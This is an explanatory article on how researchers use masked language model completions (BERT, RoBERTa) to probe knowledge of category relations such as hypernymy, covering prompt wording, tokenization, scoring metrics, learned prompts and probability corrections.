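# Masked language model completions as evidence of what models know about categories

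## Masked language models and category relations

A masked language model is a neural network that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides of them. Given the sentence "A robin is a [MASK]", where the marker in brackets stands for a hidden word, such a model gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. For BERT, the best known of these models, the three likeliest words are "robin", "bird" and "pigeon", in that order. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, recorded this answer. They use the sentence to illustrate a popular way of testing what language models know: the researcher writes a sentence with a blank, reads off the model's completion, and counts "bird" as a success. (If only the top word counts, BERT fails this one. If the researcher lets it choose only among nine categories,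 "bird" comes first.)

BERT's training text was ordinary prose, with no labels marking which things are birds and which are tools. If "bird" still ranks near the top of its completions, the network may have learned some of what people know about categories: which things belong together, which category contains which, and where a category ends. It may instead have learned habits of wording that happen to give the same answer.

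### How the models learn to fill blanks

Language models split text into tokens, which are whole words for common words and pieces of words for rare ones. BERT has a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and can fill a single blank only with a token from that vocabulary.

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict the original tokens at a random 15% of positions in each passage. They replaced 80% of these tokens with the mask marker and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. They didn't mask every picked token because the marker never appears when people later adapt the model to a task such as sorting reviews, and a network that had only made predictions at markers would be badly prepared for text without them.

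At each picked position the network computes a vector and converts it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss

−Σ log p(xᵢ | x̃)

where x̃ is the altered passage, xᵢ is the original token at position i, and the sum runs over the picked positions. The loss is small when the network gave a high probability to the word that the passage really had. Truth does not enter into it. If a book has the sentence "A robin is a small bird", then the right answer after "is a" is "small", and "bird" is a mistake.

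BERT predicts a masked word from the text on both sides of it, whereas causal language models, such as those in the GPT series, predict each token only from the text before it. In "A ____ perches in its nest", a causal model can use only "A" to predict the missing word, while BERT can also use "perches in its nest". Masking makes this possible because, without it, a network that uses context from both sides through many layers could let each word indirectly "see itself", as Devlin and colleagues put it, which would make predicting the word trivial.

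BERT had a second training task, which was to judge whether one text segment actually followed another. This was true for half the pairs. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The model came in two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

RoBERTa is the other model that most category studies use. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's design and changed the training recipe:

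- They used over 160 gigabytes of text where BERT had 16, adding news, web pages and stories.
- They dropped the next-sentence task, after finding that models did as well or slightly better without it.
- They enlarged the vocabulary to about 50,000 tokens, built up from bytes so that it can encode any text at all.
- They chose new tokens to hide each time a passage came round. BERT's training had cycled through ten fixed versions of each passage.

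For research on categories, the differences in training text and vocabulary probably matter most. RoBERTa's training included far more examples of "robin" near "bird" than BERT's did. A word that is a single token in one model's vocabulary can be two or three tokens in the other's, which makes a fair comparison harder.

Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the strongest general models in 2026 are causal. Masked prediction is still used in encoders, compact networks that turn text into vectors for tasks such as classification. Hugging Face's *RoBERTa base model* page showed about 10 million downloads in one month in mid-2026. Diffusion language models such as LLaDA and Dream also use masked prediction. *Unmask the State* (Kong, Choi and Jo, 2026) describes them as an alternative to left-to-right generation. They start from a partly masked text and fill it in over many steps,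 in no fixed order.

In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested 21 causal and 8 masked language models on facts with a fixed list of possible answers. The masked models were competitive in accuracy but much more overconfident. For RoBERTa base, confidence and accuracy differed by about 48 percentage points on average, compared with 30 for a causal model of about the same size. This is a good reason not to treat a masked model's probabilities as degrees of certainty.

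### The relations under test

"Category knowledge" covers several different things, and a model could do well on one and badly on another.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernym | The more general word in an is-a relation | "bird", for "robin" |
| Hyponym | The more specific word in an is-a relation | "robin", for "bird" |
| Co-hyponyms | Words that share a hypernym | "robin" and "hawk" |
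| Part-whole relation | The link between a thing and what it is part of | "brim" and "hat" |
| Typicality | How good an example of its category people judge a member to be | A robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is |
| Category boundary | The line, sometimes blurred, between what belongs to a category and what does not | Whether a tomato counts as a vegetable |

*Automatic Acquisition of Hyponyms from Large Text Corpora* (Hearst, 1992) gives a working test for the is-a relation. X is a hyponym of Y if native speakers accept the sentence "An X is a (kind of) Y." The probe "A robin is a ____" seems natural because it is almost exactly that sentence with the end removed.

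The is-a relation has a direction, since every robin is a bird but not every bird is a robin. It is also transitive, so if a sugar maple is a maple, a maple is a tree and a tree is a plant, then a sugar maple is also a tree and a plant. A blank after "A sugar maple is a" therefore has at least three right answers, and a study that accepts only one of them will mark some true completions wrong. Typicality, unlike the is-a relation, comes in degrees, so a penguin can be fully a bird but a poor example of one.

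### Dictionaries and people as yardsticks

Many researchers score completions against WordNet, an English dictionary designed for computer programs. It groups words with the same meaning into sets, each representing one sense, and links the sets with pointers (Miller, 1995). "Leaf" belongs to three sets: the part of a plant, the sheet of paper and the hinged flap of a table. A noun sense usually has only one hypernym, so the noun senses form a hierarchy that a program can climb. Separate pointers mark part-whole relations. By 1995 the database held more than 118,000 word forms and 90,000 senses.

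WordNet does not record how typical a member is of its category, so robins and penguins have the same kind of link to birds. To find out which members come to mind, researchers use category norms, which they collect by giving people a category, asking for members, and counting the replies. For "bird", Kantner and Lindsay (2014) list eagle, robin, bluejay, cardinal and hawk among the usual answers. According to the 2026 paper *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing*, the most widely used norms are those of William Battig and William Montague, who asked 442 American students in 1969 to name members of 56 categories. Newer sets exist for several countries. In a British one, *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories*, people had 60 seconds per category, and 50 of the categories were abstract.

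Category norms also have a weakness, because they record which members people think of, and people tend to think of common words. They can therefore leave out real members of a category, such as a bird that nobody names. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people directly how good an example each member is, and her ratings come closer to measuring typicality.

Ravichander and colleagues combined the two sources, taking nine categories from Battig and Montague (bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower and vegetable) and filling them with hyponyms from WordNet. They kept only nouns with a single sense, to avoid ambiguity. This gave them 576 test sentences, compared with 18 in an earlier test.

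### Where the method came from

The blank in a masked prompt comes from research on readability. In 1953 W. L. Taylor proposed measuring a passage's readability by deleting words at random and seeing how well readers could restore them. Taylor called this the cloze procedure, after "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' word for the way people see a broken circle as whole. According to Matuschak's notes on Taylor's "Cloze Procedure", Taylor distinguished it from the school exercise in which a teacher chooses the blank to test whether a pupil knows something.

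Devlin and colleagues name Taylor's cloze test as the inspiration for BERT's training, which masks words at random. A probe such as "A robin is a ____" is more like a school fill-in-the-blank exercise, because the researcher chose the blank for what the answer might reveal. The probe therefore uses the model for something its training never specifically aimed at.

The idea that ordinary text reveals category relations is also older than neural language models. Hearst noticed that certain phrases, especially "Y such as X", nearly always signal an is-a relation. A reader who has never heard of a Bambara ndang can infer from "The bow lute, such as the Bambara ndang" that it is a kind of bow lute. Hearst wrote a program that searched 8.6 million words of an encyclopedia for this pattern. Among 7,067 sentences containing "such as", it found 152 relations between unmodified nouns. WordNet already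 contained both words in 106 cases, and in 61 of those it also had the relation. The others included sensible additions, such as penguins as seabirds, and odd ones, such as a king as an institution. Hearst had little success using the same approach for part-whole relations, because the phrases that express them also express other things.

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) query the trained network directly. Their test set, LAMA (Language Model Analysis), turns facts from databases into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ____". They count a model as knowing a fact if it can fill the blank correctly.

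On about 34,000 facts covering 41 relations, the larger BERT ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time and in the top ten about 60% of the time. A conventional program scored 33.8%, but it was given sentences known to state the facts and extra help in matching names. BERT's result was therefore impressive for a model with no training on the task.

One of the 41 relations was "is a subclass of", which is another name for the is-a relation. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ____", BERT gave roughly three quarters of the probability to "dogs", followed by "breeds", "dog", "cattle" and "sheep". The answer key had "dog", so "dogs" is wrong under strict scoring, though few people would take that answer to mean that BERT didn't know the category.

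### What a correct answer could mean

A model that completes the sentence with "bird" may simply have stored the phrase. Encyclopedias and children's books contain sentences like "A robin is a bird", and a network can reproduce them without representing how the words are related. Ravichander and colleagues found that BERT did better on pairs that Wikipedia contains in exactly this form, and suggested that it might be working as a "sophisticated n-gram index", a lookup table of short word sequences.

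A looser explanation is association. "Robin" and "bird" appear in the same texts, so either word raises the probability of the other, regardless of the sentence's meaning. Petroni and colleagues warned that their own results might have this explanation, with BERT linking subjects to objects because they occur together, without anything like understanding. Some of BERT's near misses fit this explanation. For example, its third choice after "A car is a" is "driver", which is associated with cars but isn't a category they belong to.

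The strongest interpretation is that the model has learned the category relation itself. It would then have some internal equivalent of "is a kind of" that holds from robin to bird but not from bird to robin, and it could apply this relation to animals that rarely appeared in its training data, in wording that never appeared there.

A single correct completion cannot distinguish between these readings, because all of them predict it. Hearst's program correctly classified the Bambara ndang as a bow lute by matching the words "such as", which is not evidence that it knew anything about lutes. The readings make different predictions about harder cases. If the model is repeating stored phrases, its success should depend on which phrases its training text contained. If it relies on association, it should often produce related words of the wrong kind, and changing what the sentence says about the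 robin should make little difference. If it has grasped the relation, it should give the same answer when the question is reworded. More than one reading can be true of the same network, which could have memorized "robin is a bird" and still infer that a less familiar species is a bird.

Whether it matters that a model is repeating stored phrases depends on what the researcher wants from it. Ravichander and colleagues distinguish an "instrumentative" perspective, in which the model is a tool for extracting facts, from an "agentive" one, in which it is treated as an agent and researchers study what it knows or can do. They class LAMA as instrumentative. Stored phrases are good enough for filling a database with the names of birds, as long as they are correct, but they are not enough to support the claim that BERT knows what a bird is.

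The same evidence supports opposite views depending on whether the model is treated as a tool or as an agent. Petroni and colleagues found that some wordings of a question worked better than others, and they argued that their scores were therefore a lower bound on what the model knows. They pointed out that an ordinary database also returns nothing if the user types "is-working-for" where it expects "works-for". This is a fair defence of a tool, but it comes close to admitting that an agent lacks the knowledge, since a person who knows that a robin is a bird still knows it when someone rephrases the question. Ravichander and colleagues also worry that a researcher may choose a sentence so skilfully that matching the template looks the same as understanding the relation. They ask for consistency checks and controls in every such study, including those that skip completions and train a probing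 classifier, a small separate model that predicts a property from the network's internal vectors.

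## From a sentence with a blank to a ranked list of words

Between writing "A hammer is a ____" and reporting that BERT answered "tool", a researcher makes several small decisions, and some of them can turn a failure into a success. The basic procedure is short:

1. Write the prompt, with the model's own mask marker in the gap. BERT and RoBERTa have different markers, and each model reads the other's as ordinary text.
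2. Add the markers that opened and closed each text during training.
3. Run the network. At the masked position it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function.
5. Remove any tokens that shouldn't count, and sort the rest.

The softmax function is

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v))

where z(w) is the logit of token w and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The results are positive and add up to 1. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's comes out about 2.7 times as probable. Softmax never changes the order of the tokens, so anyone who only wants the top word can skip it. It matters once someone adds up probabilities over several words or averages them over several prompts.

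The full stop after the blank is easy to forget. In *What BERT Is Not* (2020), Ettinger put a full stop and an end marker after every blank to make BERT more likely to predict a single word rather than the start of a phrase. Without them, an adjective such as "small" is a sensible guess because a noun could follow.

The tokenizer for RoBERTa (Liu et al.) treats a space as part of the token that follows it, so a word has one token at the very start of a text and another in the middle of a sentence. "Hello" is token 31414 without the space and token 20920 with it. Someone who looks up "bird" without its space will read the score of the wrong token and will probably greatly underestimate RoBERTa's knowledge.

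### Open and closed candidate sets

An open candidate set lets every token in the vocabulary compete, including punctuation, word pieces and the subject of the sentence itself. A closed set admits only words from a list, which may have thousands of entries or just two. (Either way the answer has to be a single token; longer words need a different kind of score.)

To compare models fairly, studies often rank the right token against a fixed set of candidates. Petroni and colleagues did this, and *CoLAKE* (2020) used the roughly 18,000 case-sensitive tokens that all its models shared. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) instead dropped about 15% of the LAMA facts for RoBERTa, so that RoBERTa's vocabulary contained every remaining answer. The paper warns that its BERT and RoBERTa scores are therefore not directly comparable.

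The choice of candidate words can greatly affect the result. On Ettinger's 18 sentences of the form "A robin is a ____", BERT-large ranked the right category first 44.4% of the time when the candidates were its whole vocabulary. When Ettinger compared only the true category with a false one, such as "bird" with "tree", BERT-large gave the true one the higher probability every time.

The lower figure understates what the model knows, because all the errors were repetitions of the subject, as in "A daisy is a daisy", which is true but uninformative. The perfect score required little knowledge, since any association between "robin" and "bird" is enough to rank "bird" above "tree". The list also leaves out words like "pigeon", which would reveal whether the model was only producing related words. The nine categories that Ravichander and colleagues used make a harder test than two words do, but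 they leave out such words too.

Words can also be grouped without closing the set. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that stand for the same answer. It does this for judging reviews, where "marvelous" is one of several tokens that count as "positive". The same sum would let "dog" and "dogs" count as one answer to "English bulldog is a subclass of ____".

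### The article before the blank

In English, the article before a blank limits which words can fill it, because "an" goes with words that start with a vowel sound. Ettinger tried both articles on BERT-large. After "A hammer is a", its five most likely words were, in order, hammer, tool, weapon, nail and device. After "A hammer is an", they were object, instrument, axe, implement and explosive. BERT sometimes breaks the rule (Ettinger found "An ant is not a ant"), but it mostly follows it, so a researcher who picks one article excludes a large part of the vocabulary regardless of what the sentence means.

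Ravichander and colleagues chose the article to fit the expected answer, so they wrote "A moth is an ____" because the answer was "insect". *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) objects that this makes it impossible to separate what BERT knows about moths from what it inferred from the article. *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting* (Hanna and Mareček, 2021) always used "a" in its basic prompt, which gives no clue but makes BERT very unlikely to predict "animal" or "instrument".

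Cao and colleagues run the model on both versions and merge the two lists:

p(w) = f(a) · p(w after "a") + f(an) · p(w after "an")

Here f(a) and f(an) are the relative frequencies of the two articles in a large corpus of American English. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "a" makes up 85% of the articles, that "tool" has a probability of 0.20 after "a", and that "object" has a probability of 0.40 after "an". The merged scores are 0.17 for "tool" and 0.06 for "object", so "tool" ranks higher even though "object" had the higher probability before weighting.

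This is clearly better than picking one article, but it uses the same weights for every noun. Someone about to call a moth an insect will write "an", so the general frequency of "an" is probably too low for moths. The model's own probabilities for "a" and "an" after "A moth is" would fit each noun better, though they add another prediction that could be wrong.

### Scoring the list

Suppose the answer key for "A hammer is a ____" contains only "tool". The table shows the scores for BERT-large's list before and after the researcher removes the repeated subject, "hammer".

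| Measure | Definition | Full list | Without "hammer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 1 | 1 if the first word is correct, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Precision at 5 | Share of the top five words that are correct | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Top-5 accuracy | 1 if a correct word is among the top five, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the position of the correct word | 1/2 | 1 |
| Recall at 5 | Share of all the correct answers that are in the top five | 1 | 1 |

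Studies average these scores over all their test words, and the average of the reciprocal ranks is the mean reciprocal rank. Hanna and Mareček count only the first five completions and give 0 if the right word isn't there. Readers need to check which "top five" score a paper uses, because the maximums differ. Ettinger's accuracy at k = 5 is the top-5 accuracy in the table, so it can reach 100%, while precision at 5 can't exceed 20% when there is only one correct answer.

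Removing the subject from the list of completions doesn't always put a correct category first. For "A daisy is a ____", BERT-large's top five words are daisy, rose, flower, berry and tree, in that order. Without "daisy", the first word is "rose", which is a co-hyponym (another kind of flower) rather than a category that includes daisies. Precision at 1 stays at 0, and the reciprocal rank of "flower" rises only from 1/3 to 1/2.

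Excluding repeats also helps some prompts more than others. In Hanna and Mareček's tests, it nearly doubled precision at 1 for "is a type of ____", from 16.2% to 31.4%, but raised it only from 48.3% to 50.3% for "a ____, such as". A comparison of prompts therefore depends partly on whether the researcher excludes repeats.

Accepting only one correct answer is often too strict. An orange is a fruit, and "orange" is also a color. Cao and colleagues point out that if a test has a separate item for each answer, the model can get at most half the marks, because only one word can come first. They instead use sets of correct answers and measure precision at 1, where any member of the set counts, and recall at k, where k is normally the size of the set. If the set for "hammer" contained both "tool" and "device", BERT-large's recall at 2 would be 1/2 and its recall at 5 would be 1.

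Hanna and Mareček get their larger answer sets from WordNet. In WordNet precision at k, a completion is correct if it appears anywhere above the test word in the hierarchy, so both "tree" and "plant" count for "oak". They also accept the answer in their original dataset, because WordNet has gaps, such as not listing "boat" above "yacht". The measure is still imperfect, since WordNet's senses are very fine-grained and the measure can reject answers that most people would accept.

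### What wording does to the list

Gao and Langlais (2023), in *RaTE*, give a vivid example of how much wording matters. They wanted to check taxonomies that programs had built from restaurant reviews, and they used a masked model to test each pair of a category and a member. For "seafood" and "shrimp" they tried eleven prompts:

| Prompt | Top five completions | Rank of "seafood" |
|---|---|---|
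| ____ such as shrimp | sides, food, seafood, fish, shrimp | 3 |
| shrimp is a type of ____ | dish, thing, food, sauce, seafood | 5 |
| shrimp is an example of ____ | that, this, shrimp, food, seafood | 5 |
| My favorite ____ is shrimp | dish, thing, part, item, roll | 16 |
| A ____ such as shrimp | lot, variety, side, combination, protein | 40 |
| ____ shrimp | fried, no, garlic, coconut, fresh | 117 |
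| shrimp is a kind of ____ | joke, thing, dish, treat, disappointment | 146 |
| An ____ such as shrimp | ingredient, item, option, order, animal | 197 |
| shrimp ____ | salad, cocktail, pasta, soup, rice | 359 |
| shrimp is a ____ | joke, must, winner, favorite, hit | 959 |
| shrimp is an ____ | option, issue, experience, art, order | 4,407 |

Someone who had tried only "shrimp is a ____" would have concluded that the model had not learned that shrimp is seafood. Grammar probably explains some of the variation between prompts. People rarely write "a seafood", so the word is likely to rank low after an article, and adding "A" to the start of "____ such as shrimp" drops it from third to fortieth.

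"A type of" (5th) and "a kind of" (146th) mean the same thing, and grammar can't explain the gap between them. The cause may just be that "a kind of joke" is a common phrase. The gap also seems peculiar to this example, because Hanna and Mareček replaced "type" with "kind", "category" and "sort" over 863 words and found no significant difference. Two prompts can work equally well on average even if one is much worse for a particular word.

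The rank is informative if the prompt stays fixed. With the prompt "is a type of ____", a BERT model ranked "seafood" first for lobster and third for mussel and clam, but 57th for beef and 73rd for chicken.

Gao and Langlais pool the prompts and accept a pair if the category appears among the top ten completions of any of them. This rule easily accepts shrimp as a kind of seafood, but every extra prompt gives a wrong pair another chance to pass. "Salad" is the top completion of "shrimp ____", so the rule also accepts shrimp as a kind of salad.

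### Mined prompts and averages

Trying out wordings by hand is slow, and Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) automated it in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*. They started from the LAMA facts and collected separate training pairs for each relation. Their program searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both words of a pair and kept the words between them, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" became "x was born in y". When the useful words lay elsewhere in the sentence, the program found them by analysing the sentence's grammar. A second method translated an existing prompt into German and back to get paraphrases.

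For the is-a relation, the mined prompt "x is a type of y" scored 22.7 percentage points higher than LAMA's "x is a subclass of y". Jiang and colleagues attribute such gains to wording that is more common in ordinary text. Hardly anyone writes "is a subclass of" outside a database. Replacing "was created in" with "was made in" also raised accuracy on countries of origin by 10.8 points.

They also combined prompts by averaging the logarithms of a word's probabilities:

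s(y) = (1/K) Σ log P(y | x, tᵢ)

where x is the subject, y is the candidate answer and t₁ to t_K are the K prompts. Averaging logarithms punishes a word that any one prompt makes very unlikely. Suppose "tool" has a probability of 0.10 under each of two prompts, while "weapon" has 0.40 under one and 0.001 under the other. A plain average puts "weapon" ahead, at about 0.20 against 0.10. With logarithms "weapon" drops to the equivalent of 0.02, and "tool" wins. Jiang and colleagues got better results this way. It would be a bad way of merging the lists for "a" and "an", however, because almost every noun is very unlikely after one of the two, and Cao and colleagues are right to add up plain probabilities there.

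The smaller BERT ranked the right answer first for 31.1% of the facts with LAMA's own prompts, 34.1% with the best single prompts, and 39.6% with a weighted combination of prompts, with weights fitted to the training pairs. The figure rises to 52.6% if a fact counts whenever at least one prompt retrieves it. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) likewise concludes, from a newer test with many prompts per fact, that models hold more knowledge than the best single template reveals. That is probably true, but a model given dozens of attempts will also get some answers right by luck.

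The answers in LAMA are unevenly distributed, so a model can often be right by guessing a common one. For example, French is the answer to more than half the native-language questions. A program that ignored the subject and always gave a relation's most common answer would score 22.0%. Jiang and colleagues therefore also scored each distinct answer separately and averaged those scores, which lowers the same program's score to 2.2%. The weighted combination improved on LAMA's prompts by 3.8 points on this stricter measure, from 22.8% to 26.6%, compared with 8.5 points on the ordinary one.

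### Prompts that a program learns

Shin and colleagues went further and let a program write the prompt. AutoPrompt starts with the subject, a few placeholder tokens and the blank. It then improves the placeholders, which Shin and colleagues call trigger tokens, in small steps:

1. For one trigger token, compute the gradient, which is the direction in which its input vector would have to move to make the right answers more probable.
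2. Score every word in the vocabulary by how far its own vector points in that direction, and keep the best few as candidates.
3. Run the model with each candidate in place, and keep the one that gives the right answers the highest probability.
4. Repeat until the prompt stops improving.

The resulting prompts are usually gibberish, such as "x supporters studied politicians musician turned ____" for people's occupations. But the method reached a precision at 1 of 43.3% on LAMA, compared with 34.1% for the best single prompts of Jiang and colleagues.

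Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of words. Their method, OptiPrompt, tunes the input vectors directly and scored 48.6%. They then asked whether scores like these still measure BERT's factual knowledge. A learned prompt is trained on up to a thousand correct pairs for the relation, so it may encode answers from those pairs. For example, AutoPrompt's prompt for positions people have held, "x explorers voting municipal → consecrated ____", makes BERT predict "bishop" for every person in the test.

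To check, they tuned prompts for a copy of BERT with random parameters. Such a network stores no facts, so any correct answers must come from the training pairs. On the is-a relation, OptiPrompt still got 15.9% of the answers right, all by producing the most common answer in the training data. When only the word vectors were random, it got 26.2%.

Zhong and colleagues then split the facts in two. A fact is "easy" if a simple word-counting program or either of two scrambled BERTs could get it right after training on the same pairs. The rest are "hard". For the is-a relation ("x is a subclass of y"), the smaller BERT had these scores:

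| Prompt | All 964 facts | 374 easy facts | 590 hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA's hand-written prompt | 30.7% | 32.9% | 29.3% |
| Best of the hand-written prompt and its paraphrases | 14.7% | 28.3% | 6.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 54.9% | 79.1% | 39.5% |
| OptiPrompt | 64.7% | 92.2% | 47.3% |

Most of the improvement from learned prompts is on the easy facts, but they also beat the hand-written prompt on the hard ones by 10 to 18 points. They therefore seem to bring out some category knowledge that "is a subclass of" misses, though Zhong and colleagues caution that some hard facts might be predictable from the training pairs in ways they didn't try. The is-a relation is a favourable case for AutoPrompt, whose lead on hard facts over all 41 relations was only 2.4 points.

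The second row shows the risk of choosing prompts by their training scores. The paraphrase that scored highest on the training pairs did worse on the test than the prompt it replaced, and with it the model answered "category" for "edible mushroom".

Readable prompts can also favor common answers. One of the paraphrases that Jiang and colleagues selected only adds "a" before the blank in LAMA's "x has the position of ____". This change raised the share of people whom BERT called a bishop from 9.5% to 50.9%, when the true share was 27.3%.

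Shin and colleagues recommended prompts over probing classifiers because a classifier has its own parameters, which can learn the task without relying on the model under study. Learned prompts have a milder form of the same weakness, and *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, also warns that they can overfit to the distribution of answers. Hanna and Mareček allow only prompts that a person can understand and that need no training pairs. That policy is safer for claims about what a model knows, though it lowers accuracy somewhat. A study that uses learned prompts should at least report what they achieve on a random network.

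### Which relations suit a blank

Even a well-chosen prompt may have the wrong format for some questions. In *The Maskability Index*, Pouramini and Afsharizadeh (2026) measure whether a relation works better with a mask to fill or with an unfinished sentence to continue. They use T5, which can handle either format because its training included both restoring hidden stretches of text and writing from left to right.

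They first measure how deeply the right answer is buried. For each token of the answer they take its position in the model's ranked list, and they average these positions to get the DepthRank. For a waitress's reason for working, the answer "to earn money" had tokens at positions 1, 53 and 1, which gives a DepthRank of 18.33. The Maskability Index is then

MI = (DR(continue) − DR(mask)) / DR(continue)

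where DR(continue) and DR(mask) are the mean DepthRanks in the two formats, over a sample of five examples. If masking moves the answers from an average position of 100 to 60, the index is 40%. A negative index means that the unfinished sentence works better.

Pouramini and Afsharizadeh tested nine relations from a database of everyday knowledge. The index was between 35% and 48% for six of them, including where things are found, what they are used for and what properties they have. It was much lower for what a person wants (19%), needs (4%) or intends (−66%). Answers for the first six relations are usually a word or two, while wants and intentions take a phrase.

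The is-a relation is not among the nine. Its answers are mostly short nouns like "bird" and "tool", so it probably belongs with the relations that suit a blank, but this was not tested with the index. The index also depends on the model, and very common tokens distort it. For example, the "to" at the start of "to earn money" is so easy to predict that it lowers the whole average.

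## Scoring long words and correcting for common ones

The cased version of BERT, which keeps capital letters, can complete "A lion is a ____" with "animal" but not with "carnivore", because a blank holds only one token and the model splits "carnivore" into several. At most it could rank the first piece of "carnivore" highly, but few people reading the list of completions would recognize the word from that piece.

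Most tests that use a blank leave out words that the model splits into several tokens. These are mostly rare words, so the tests include "bird" and "tool" but miss many less familiar categories.

The set of usable questions also depends on the model. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, looked up the names of 194 countries and found that cased BERT splits 32% of them and uncased BERT 27%. "Togo", for example, is two tokens in cased BERT and one in uncased BERT. For RoBERTa they report 88%, and they calculate that its base version would lose 67% of the LAMA facts about what something is an instance of. Those two figures are probably too high, since *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* lost only about 15% of LAMA facts to RoBERTa's vocabulary. *BEAR*'s count would also discard every fact about musical instruments, although words like "guitar" and "piano" are common.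 Wiland and colleagues may have looked the words up without the space that RoBERTa attaches to a word in mid-sentence.

Putting several blanks in a row doesn't solve the problem, because the researcher has to decide in advance how many pieces the answer has. The model also predicts each blank from the visible text alone, independently of the other blanks, as Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023) point out in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" were equally good answers to "She lives in ____ ____", "New Angeles" would score as well as either. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022), which tests how models link household objects to rooms, tried one blank per word for names like "shower curtain", but the results were no better than those from scoring "curtain" alone.

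### Scoring a sentence token by token

Another approach is to write the long word into the sentence and measure how well everything fits together. The researcher makes one copy of the sentence for each token, hides a different token in each copy, and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens:

PLL(S) = Σ log p(wᵢ | all other tokens)

This is the pseudo-log-likelihood of the sentence S, where wᵢ is the token at position i and the sum runs over all positions. Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, argued that BERT's training roughly maximizes this quantity. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, tested it for ranking sentences. Computing it takes one run of the network per token, so it is slower than filling a single blank.

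For a causal model, which predicts each token from the earlier ones, the corresponding sum is the log-probability of the sentence. The masked version isn't a log-probability, because each term is conditioned on all the other tokens in the sentence. Salazar and colleagues illustrate the difference with "San Francisco". GPT-2 gives it a score of −8.69, of which −7.75 comes from "San", an unlikely way to start a text. RoBERTa's total is −1.01, because "San" is almost certain given "Francisco". The pseudo-log-likelihood mostly measures how well the words predict each other, so even a rare name scores well if its parts are predictable from one another.

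This helps when choosing between possible transcripts of speech, where Salazar and colleagues used RoBERTa's scores to cut one system's word errors by 30%. But it causes trouble when the candidates are words of different lengths. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (Renner, Denis and colleagues, 2023) repeats an example from Misra and colleagues in which a tokenizer cuts "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich". The second piece is nearly certain given the first, and the first is easy to guess from the second. Since rare words are the ones that get split, the score can rank ostriches above robins, even though robins are more typical birds.

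Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, offer a simple repair. When they score one piece of a word, they also hide the later pieces of the same word. They compared this with hiding all of its pieces. The table shows what each method does to "ostrich" in "An ostrich is a bird", using invented probabilities:

| What the model cannot see | p("ostr") | p("ich") | Score for "ostrich" |
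|---|---|---|---|
| Only the piece being scored | 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.12 |
| That piece and the later ones | 0.002 | 0.99 | −6.22 |
| All pieces of the word | 0.002 | 0.01 | −10.82 |

If "robin" is a single token with a probability of 0.02, it scores −3.91 under all three methods. The original method puts "ostrich" far ahead of "robin", but the repair puts "ostrich" behind. Hiding every piece of "ostrich" lowers its score further, because the model then has to predict "ich" without "ostr" as context. Renner and colleagues chose this last method for their typicality scores. It prevents the inflation, but Kauf and Ivanova's results suggest that it penalizes split words too heavily.

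Kauf and Ivanova tested the methods on 782 pairs of simple sentences, such as "The traveler lost the souvenir". BERT splits about a fifth of the words in these sentences into multiple tokens. Under the original method, sentences with more tokens tended to get better scores, although longer sentences should on average be less probable. The repair reversed this tendency, brought BERT's scores closer to GPT-2's, and made them follow word frequency more closely.

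The repair raised RoBERTa base's accuracy from 85.4% to 86.7% on a benchmark where the model must pick the grammatical sentence from two nearly identical ones. The gain is small, but most of those pairs differ by a single word. The choice of scoring method probably matters more for a list of animals, where some names are one token and others are three.

### Words that fit after any subject

Some single-token words rank high just because they are common in a certain kind of sentence. "Thing" fits after "is a" almost regardless of the subject. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, developed a correction for this while studying social bias. To see how strongly BERT associates "he" with "programmer", they took three steps:

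1. Give the model "[MASK] is a programmer" and read off the probability of "he".
2. Hide "programmer" as well, and read off the probability of "he" in the first blank. This is the prior.
3. Take the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second.

For categories the word of interest is the subject, so the corrected score of a completion w is

log [ p(w | "A robin is a ____") / p(w | "A ____ is a ____") ]

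where w goes in the last blank of both sentences. With invented probabilities, the correction could work like this:

| Completion | Probability after "A robin is a" | Probability with the subject hidden | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thing | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| bird | 0.04 | 0.001 | 40 | 3.69 |

Correcting for common words replaces "thing" with "bird" at the top of the ranking, because the word "robin" makes "bird" 40 times as likely but hardly changes the probability of "thing".

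The correction matters when a researcher compares different words for the same blank. It makes no difference for comparing the probability of "bird" after "robin" with its probability after "hammer" in the same template, because both scores have the same prior, which cancels out.

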